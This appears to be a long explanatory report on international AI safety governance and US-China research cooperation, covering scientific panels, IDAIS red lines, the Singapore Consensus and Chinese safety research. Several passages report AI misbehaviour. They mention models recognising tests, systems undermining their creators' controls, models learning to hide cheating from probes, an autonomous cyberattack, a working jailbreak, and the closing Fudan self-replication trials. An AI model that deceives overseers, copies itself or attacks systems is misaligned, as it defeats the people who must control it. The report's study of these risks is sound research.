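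Britain's government commissions the report, and its secretariat is based in UK AISI, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback, while the independent experts under Bengio had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues.

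The arrangement differs from that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and gives every government a chance to weaken a sentence, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown later. The AI report's authors can write what they think the evidence supports, but a government that nominates an adviser does not commit itself to the report's conclusions by doing so.

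A yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field, so the *International AI Safety Report* has shorter updates between editions. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

### What the 2026 edition found, and who backed it

The 2026 edition concluded that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected and that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. It described the methods for managing those risks as improving but still insufficient.

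In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which weakens the evidence from any test done before release. Open-weight models had narrowed their gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases, a finding that China Daily reported. By December 2026 the gap was about three months on the measure Raschka uses.

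China has an adviser on the panel, and the report presents Chinese policy as an example for others. It describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which sorts risks into categories and suggests countermeasures for each stage of an AI system's life. It also notes voluntary safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies. The state-run China Daily gave this part prominence in its coverage, a small sign that Beijing sees some value in being cited favorably in the report.

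The United States did not back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it was published, although it had supported the previous one. The practical loss is hard to measure. American researchers can still contribute as individuals, and the findings depend on published studies, many of them American. But the US government, whose country has the most advanced developers, now has no adviser on the panel and would find the report easier to ignore in a dispute.

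### The United Nations panel

The UN's own scientific body, by contrast, gets its authority from member states, which decided in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create both an expert panel on AI and a political dialogue. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025 in a resolution adopted without a vote, which the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI, a restriction already in the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). They therefore cannot take up military AI, the subject of the American and Chinese presidents' agreement about nuclear weapons.

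The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and they elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The rules also call for regional and gender balance, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The UN's telecommunications agency, its education and science agency, and its digital technology office jointly reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly as a single list.

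The Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The list was approved by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records what the delegates said. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation not to try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so the objection is probably about where its work might lead. Ukraine supported the panel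 but abstained, saying the Russian nominee managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements. China wanted the members to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a core issue.

The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs and published its preliminary report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's contents. The panel covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, a much wider scope than that of the International AI Safety Report. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China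 about 15%. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, on the grounds that this would politicise the evidence. The panel did warn policymakers that if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to act.

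Bengio led both reports, so some overlap was likely. Experts at a closed discussion in July 2026 saw the two converging on risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that does not name the speakers. This agreement is useful to a government that wants one clear account, but it is weaker as independent confirmation because the reports share a chairman and draw on much of the same research. The UN panel's advantage is its standing with countries that had no part in the Bletchley process.

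### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political half of the UN's work on AI, met for the first time in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It was open to all 193 member states as well as companies, researchers and campaigners, and several thousand people from more than 170 countries came. They discussed safety, human rights, oversight, AI's opportunities, and the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

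More than 1,500 written submissions had come in over the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This also helps explain the summits, since a forum in which each government has an equal voice will tend to move towards access and development, whatever scientists and civil society groups prefer.

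The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Washington had voted against the panel five months earlier, so sending even a working-level official showed some engagement. But a country that cared about the meeting would have sent a minister or cabinet member.

The first co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They acknowledged that countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

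The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Besides running the meeting, the co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). This makes their task harder than their predecessors'. The outcome of the consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The panel must present its findings at each Dialogue and has begun to publish short thematic briefs in the meantime.

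No one has yet authorised a third Dialogue. The scientific panel's members serve until February 2029, so the panel could outlast the political Dialogue it was created to inform.

### China's proposals

China has supported the UN's work while offering its own alternatives. In October 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which stressed national sovereignty and treating AI as a global public good. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on development, safety and international cooperation. The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event.

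The plan has 13 points, and most concern infrastructure, data, open-source development, standards and help for poorer countries. The one on safety calls for a system of risk testing and evaluation, information sharing between countries about threats, and arrangements for responding to emergencies. As written, these proposals are close to what the Network's members do, but the plan does not specify which institutions would run the tests or what China would share.

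Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference. A year later, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the signing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), although WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system. Caixin Global (2026) linked WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure.

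Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the resulting 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. The only European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the Network, so it would be an obvious go-between if the two decided to compare test methods.

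China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). He also said that China would keep working to bring the organisation into operation, so WAICO was not yet a working institution in late 2026.

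The agreement provides for a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Chinese officials have announced three areas of work:

- building AI capacity in developing countries through training, technical cooperation and joint research
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
- supporting the UN's role in AI governance

Safety testing is not among WAICO's three priorities. Its founding documents mention safe and trustworthy AI, and RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards as one of WAICO's main functions. The standards could eventually include ones for testing, and the council can create working groups on any subject. But officials also promised Xinhua's reporters that membership would not bring unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development (孙 and 周, 2026, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*).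 WAICO is therefore unlikely to begin by examining its members' models.

The closest China came to offering joint testing was at a UN telecommunications summit in Geneva in July 2026, where the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. The invitation is open to organisations as well as states, so a foreign university or testing company could accept it without its government joining anything.

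Outside opinion of WAICO is mostly sceptical. Researchers at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, consider China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far, though they warn Europe against dismissing it. Some of the experts in the July discussion called it an exercise in optics, with no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members is hard to reconcile with SESEC's list, in which 10 of the 29 original signatories are African. SESEC more usefully asks whether members with limited technology of their own will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards.

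The United States has also been building a coalition through Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Several of the experts worried that the two groups would push countries into rival camps. That has not happened to every country yet, since Kazakhstan has joined both.

### Do statements matter without enforcement?

The critics have plenty of evidence. None of the four summit declarations is binding. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused to sign in Paris and signed again in New Delhi, without taking on any obligation. The first UN Dialogue ended with a summary of disagreements. Even the Seoul commitments, the most specific of these documents, let each company set its own limits and judge whether it has kept to them.

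Defenders of the forums reply that the institutions they produced were always more important than the declarations. The institutes announced around the time of the Bletchley summit still test models, though under new names, and the Network grew out of the Seoul summit. The UN panel went ahead despite opposition from the United States and has a fixed term in which to work.

The scientific report may also have influenced binding laws. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July discussion, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on it. Participants in the same discussion said the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, lawmakers in the two rival countries are working partly from the same description of the problem. This is the best argument for the forums, but it relies on remarks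 by unnamed experts. Chinese officials could also have arrived at such broad categories on their own.

The shared evidence is limited because both reports draw mainly on what developers and researchers have published. The July participants complained that outsiders can see little of how the leading companies manage risk internally beyond the documents the companies choose to release, and a report based on those documents cannot correct for what they leave out.

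Another problem is that AI capabilities can change a lot between annual reports. If the size of the tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months, it grows a little more than threefold in a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold. Interim updates and thematic briefs reduce the reporting delay, but a diplomatic process that needs a year to prepare its next meeting can't shorten its delay this way.

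The report also depends more on Britain than its long list of nominating countries suggests, because it relies on a British commission and a secretariat inside a British agency. A future British government could end it by withdrawing funding. The UN panel is less vulnerable to a decision by any one government, but it covers so many subjects, including the environment, culture and the economy, that it has limited room for frontier safety.

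On balance, the critics are right about the declarations, but the defenders have the better case on the reports and the institutes. An institute can use a finding about safeguards whether or not its government signed the Paris declaration. Agreeing on what to do about such findings is harder. The experts in the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

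## How do researchers from rival countries work together outside government?

American and Chinese researchers meet regularly, even where their governments have no arrangement to do so. China is outside the Network, and the United States has no adviser on the International AI Safety Report, but scientists from both countries sit on the same committees and sign the same statements. They can do this because they speak only for themselves, whereas a diplomat who agrees in public that AI could escape human control has stated a national position.

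Conferences reach the most people. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries gathered in Paris in 2026 for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). Anyone can present results at such events without foreign ministry approval, though sanctions rules can limit who takes part. Specialist workshops are smaller, so people working on the same technical problem can compare methods in detail. In unofficial dialogues, scientists, former officials and policy experts draft proposals that a government might later adopt.

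### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most prominent of the unofficial dialogues, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four scientists convened them: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from AI companies.

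Nineteen people, four of them from Chinese institutions, signed the Ditchley statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces. They asked governments to register models above a certain capability level and require independent audits, and developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also called for "red lines", without yet defining them. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down it and all its copies immediately, which is impossible for a released open-weight model. The statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit opened, probably too late to affect a declaration that diplomats had already negotiated.

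The scientists defined the red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
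- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines

Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner like Bengio and Yao, signed this statement. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed it, so senior people at two Chinese developers had endorsed limits on what their own products should do.

Testers must decide much of what words such as "unduly" and "substantially" mean. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out a cyberattack on their own, but whether they crossed the red line depends on how one values the damage. The signatories anticipated the problem and asked for reliable tests before models came close to the lines.

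On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic. A press report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the officials' attendance as tacit endorsement. Neither account mentions a commitment.

In Venice that September, the group turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds that a model would reach before it got to a red line. Once a model passed a threshold, its developer would have to produce a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States would set up authorities to handle AI incidents, agree on a contingency plan, and fund research into ways to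 check each other's claims. The signatories, who included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, also asked states to keep safety research separate from their competition over capabilities. China was not part of the Network's first meeting two months later.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. This time the scientists said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They called for mandatory safety testing, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy whose chief executive signed the statement, lists Hinton, Bengio and Yao among the other signatories, along with a co-founder of the Chinese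 developer Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI.

Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts show that they discussed AI safety but don't specify which risks. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since his public speeches that week were largely about it.

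The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four original convenors among the signatories. The signatories focused on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, and predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The declaration's full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

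The London signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release, with a legal compact to make this binding. For biology, they recommended filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. A government can accept most of this without believing that AI might escape human control, so the London proposals are probably easier to adopt than the Beijing ones.

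### The Singapore Consensus

The dialogues mostly produce recommendations for governments and companies, whereas the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities records an agreement among researchers about what to study.

A committee of eight wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), using the International AI Safety Report and research agendas that companies, institutes and academics had already published. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed the draft at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and the organisers revised it through several rounds of comments. The contributors took part as individuals. "Consensus" means that they broadly agree on the list of problems, though not necessarily with every line.

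The 2025 edition sorts the problems into three groups. The first is assessing risk, meaning how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. Researchers need tests that predict how a model will behave in real use, and measurements precise enough that developers don't have to leave huge safety margins. They also need secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.

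The second group covers building trustworthy systems and follows the usual steps of safety engineering. Developers specify how the system should behave, design it to do that, and verify that it does. Each step can fail separately. For example, if a company specifies that its chatbot should keep users happy, the chatbot may pass every check against that specification and still harm a vulnerable user by agreeing with everything they say, because the specification was wrong.

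The third group covers the control of deployed systems. It includes monitoring a single system and stepping in when it misbehaves, as well as tracking how models spread and helping society adapt. The line between design and control depends on how the system is defined. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of the design if the system includes the filter, but a control if the system is the language model alone.

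After a second conference in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, Bengio and colleagues made society's resilience a fourth group, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. This group includes responding to incidents, patching vulnerable software faster and finding ways to trace what an AI agent has done. They also published a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task.

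The 2026 edition of the research agenda admits that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods will not help much unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

The two lists of contributors give a rough idea of how Chinese participation changed. The table counts everyone named, including writers and organisers, by the institution they gave.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
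|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 8 | 14 |
| Committee members at American institutions | 3 | 4 |
| Committee members at Chinese institutions | 2 | 5 |
| All named people at Chinese institutions | 15 | 22 |
| Chinese companies with staff on the list (excluding Concordia AI) | 0 | 5 |

Concordia AI accounts for two of the Chinese names in 2025 and four in 2026, so most of the growth came from elsewhere. The more important change is that companies joined. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the security firm RealAI all had someone on the 2026 list, as did the government's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. DeepSeek and Moonshot were on neither list, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on both. CAISI was on neither, although the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes took part both times.

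These figures show who helped agree on priorities, not who did research together. Co-authored papers are more direct evidence of joint research, but a count of US-China AI papers would be an imperfect measure of joint work on safety. Most AI papers are not about safety, and a database that sorts authors by employer counts a Chinese scientist at an American university as American. Attendance lists that identify people by employer have the same problem.

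### What a specialist workshop yields

On July 6, 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI held an Alignment Workshop in Seoul, alongside the machine-learning conference ICML. Nearly 200 people came from companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. Its programme committee consisted of Kimin Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai. According to the event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), conversations were off the record unless participants agreed otherwise.

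FAR.AI's write-up of the talks, also titled *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), shows researchers in different countries working on the same weakness in safety tests, which is that test conditions differ from real use. Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The scores were close only because the older model had spent longer thinking. Brown recommended testing each model with several amounts of computing power and extrapolating, since the newest models keep improving well past the limits that testers usually set.

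Changyi Li of Fudan studied how AI models behave under pressure. Some dangerous behaviour appears only with a particular mix of tools, incentives and stress, and building such situations by hand takes too long. Li's AutoControl Arena generates them automatically. It uses ordinary code for the parts that must work reliably and a language model to write the scenario, then places an agent inside and audits what it does. Models that looked safe in normal conditions often misbehaved under pressure, and stronger models sometimes did worse. The system also reproduced failures that AI companies had seen in real use, which is some evidence that its scenarios are realistic.

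Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua presented a way to check each step of an agent's work by asking whether that step made a correct decision more or less likely. The method separated sound from unsound reasoning much better than judging the final answer alone.

An evaluator who heard all three talks could combine them by giving a model plenty of computing power, putting it under pressure and then checking each of its steps. No joint statement contains advice that specific. But the three teams had worked separately, so in Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the workshop was closer to coordination than to collaboration.

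Participants also heard about flaws in each other's models. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI reported that a published jailbreak that had worked on an earlier model still worked on DeepSeek-V4 because nobody had fixed it. Chris Cundy, also of FAR.AI, warned about a popular remedy for deception, in which developers detect it with probes (tools that read a model's internal activity) and penalise it during training. Too strong a penalty mostly taught the model to hide its cheating, though training with the probe did produce honest work at some settings. Learning this from someone else's experiment could save a developer in either country months of work.

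### Private dialogues and the people they share

Some expert channels publish very little. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University is the best-established example. A newer one is a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination that Concordia AI ran in Shanghai in July 2025 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The rule makes it easier to discuss how a real crisis might unfold, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the discussion achieved anything.

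The same people appear in many of these channels. All four founders of the International Dialogues were on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Pan helped plan the Seoul workshop and contributed to the Consensus. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track 2 dialogues, also worked on the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Ideas can therefore move quickly from one meeting to the next. But agreement between these groups is not fully independent confirmation, and neither is agreement between the two scientific reports that Bengio led.

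### Did the talks change official policy?

Officials certainly heard the scientists' proposals. They attended meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, and policymakers received the Venice statement in person. The claim that the proposals impressed them comes mainly from the organisers.

Chinese leaders have since used similar language. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warns that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, three months after the London signatories made protecting it a priority.

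Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, though. MIRI, an American research institute that favours international limits on AI, traces China's interest in global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. Premier Li Qiang was already arguing in July 2025 that humans should always control AI. By the summer of 2026, it was clear even without a scientists' statement that AI could help hackers.

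The clearest parallel is a Chinese framework for managing severe risks, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The framework closely resembles the Beijing list combined with the Venice thresholds, and two of the laboratory's scientists had signed in Venice. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines at a conference in Shanghai in 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. The idea of a warning level may therefore have come to the dialogue from the laboratory.

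There is even less sign that the talks influenced the US government, which refused to sign the Paris declaration and voted against the UN panel while the meetings were going on. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles what the scientists proposed in Venice, but it came soon after a summer of serious AI incidents, which gave both governments other reasons to set it up. On the public evidence, the talks have supplied ideas and contacts, but nobody has shown that they changed a government's decision.

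Researchers' work together outside government may still be useful now that official talks have begun. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a public discussion at Brookings that October. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that technical exchanges could cover loss-of-control tests, models that recognise when someone is testing them, and secure environments for containing models. Researchers have been working on all of these. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it too early for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued that official talks matter even when they achieve little at first, because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage.

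## Who does AI safety research in China, and on what?

Universities and state-backed laboratories do most of China's AI safety research, and they employ many of the Chinese scientists in the unofficial dialogues. Britain's AI Security Institute both tests models and represents its government abroad, but in China different bodies do these jobs. CnAISDA represents the government abroad, while its member institutions do research and testing under their own names.

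### The main organisations

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is probably China's most important centre for testing AI models for severe risks. In 2025 it used Inspect, software that UK AISI developed, to test both Chinese and foreign models for them. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the laboratory's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to British and American practice. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a standards group that has called for countries to recognise each other's evaluations.

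The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does research for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has run a safety benchmark with an industry alliance since April 2024 and invites companies to register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The Ministry of Science and Technology backs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), according to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*. BAAI evaluates models and brings researchers together. A panel at its June 2024 conference was one of the first places where Chinese experts publicly favoured a national safety institute. BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. American organisations have to be more careful about working with BAAI because the US government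 put it on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

The city of Beijing has its own institute, Beijing-AISI, directed by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It appears to test Chinese models for safety. An AI safety hub also opened in the city in July 2026, and the host of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes attending its launch in *Nathan Goes to China*.

Tsinghua University has three relevant centres. Andrew Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences does technical work. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, runs an institute for AI governance. The former vice foreign minister Fu Ying runs the security centre that holds talks with Brookings. Peking University is better known for technical work on alignment, particularly by Yaodong Yang's group.

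Concordia AI, by contrast, is a private consultancy. It tracks Chinese research, evaluates models and introduces Chinese and foreign experts to each other. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that Concordia staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese safety research comes from Concordia, which also advocates for the field.

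Few other private groups do this work. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI, says independent safety researchers have "basically no money" (quoted in EconoTimes, *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026). Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but nobody has worked out how much went to AI safety. Foreign charities can't easily fund this work either, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account.

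### How CnAISDA differs from Britain's institute

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in 2023, several Chinese groups competed to become China's equivalent. Some websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute before one existed. The government settled on a coalition instead of choosing a winner, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. The coalition, CnAISDA, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

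The table compares CnAISDA as it stood in 2025 with UK AISI.

| | CnAISDA | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Coalition of existing institutions | New body inside the government |
| Budget | No separate budget found | £50 million a year at its founding |
| Staff | No dedicated staff found | More than 100 full-time |
| Main work | Representing China abroad and advising the government | Testing, research and international work |
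| Access to models | No testing of its own, though members test models | Tests some models before release, by agreement with developers |

Canada and France also use networks of existing institutions, so that structure alone does not make CnAISDA weak. Its lack of staff is a bigger limitation. Without its own engineers, it can take part in a joint test only if a member does the work. It also has no publicly documented right to see a Chinese company's unreleased model.

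CnAISDA's connection to the government is also unclear. Fu Ying has said it was established with government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has confirmed that support. But neither has said which ministry CnAISDA answers to. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, does research and provides services for industry and has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to speak for industrial development alongside the safety experts.

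CnAISDA's name strikes a balance between safety and development. The English name puts "safety" first, while the Chinese name puts "development" first and calls the group a "network" rather than an "association". In 2025 its website existed only in English, which suggests that foreigners were its main audience.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the launch of CnAISDA as a bid for a seat among the world's safety institutes, which it has not yet gained. CnAISDA has been more active at home, where it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. A year later it organised a closed-door discussion there on evaluation, standards and critical infrastructure, described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). CnAISDA would need to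 cover these subjects if it took on testing, but it has not announced any plans to do so.

CnAISDA, whose address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, is the right first contact for a foreign government that wants an official conversation. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT are better partners for a joint test because they have people who run evaluations. A university researcher can usually write to a Chinese counterpart directly, but approaching CnAISDA first may help with a sensitive project, because its leaders know which officials would need to approve the project.

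### How much research there is, and what the counts measure

Concordia's yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, is the main source of figures on Chinese output. The spring 2024 edition counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months, and 11 key research groups. The July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten, EconoTimes reports.

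Output has therefore nearly quadrupled in about two years. The recent rise, from 36 to 57 papers a month, is less certain because it compares two single months. If papers appeared at random, a monthly count would typically vary by about its square root, so the rise is a little over two standard errors. It is probably real, but papers also cluster around conference deadlines, so a rolling average would be more reliable.

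The subjects have broadened too. New topics in 2024 included the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, tests for "power-seeking", and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model). There was little work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. More recent papers deal with agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise what they are doing, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

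Anyone who counts these papers has to decide which ones are about safety. A paper on removing weapons knowledge from a model clearly qualifies. A method for making a chatbot follow instructions could be alignment research, product development or both. A filter for politically sensitive text would count as safety work under Chinese content rules, but it has nothing to do with severe risks. Two careful people could easily disagree about a tenth of the papers, which would change the April total by five or six papers.

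Anyone counting China's AI safety papers has to decide which papers are Chinese. A paper with one author in Shanghai and four in California can count for China, the United States or both, depending on the rule. A looser rule would raise China's count for every year, so the trend is more informative than the count in any one year, as long as the rule stays the same.

Even a perfect count of papers would not measure their quality. A paper that reveals a basic weakness in alignment counts the same as one that adds a few questions to an existing benchmark, and a team can split one project into three papers. Citations and conference prizes are better guides to quality, though they take time to accumulate and are biased towards fashionable subjects. Successful replication is a better guide still, but few people publish replications.

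Paper counts also miss private work. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results. Companies' disclosures are much thinner than the research literature. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

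### Three results

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University published a test of whether an AI system could copy itself. They built two agents, one using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Each agent could plan, run commands and read the results on a computer that held the model's own weights. They told each agent to replicate itself and counted a trial as a success only if a separate copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine.

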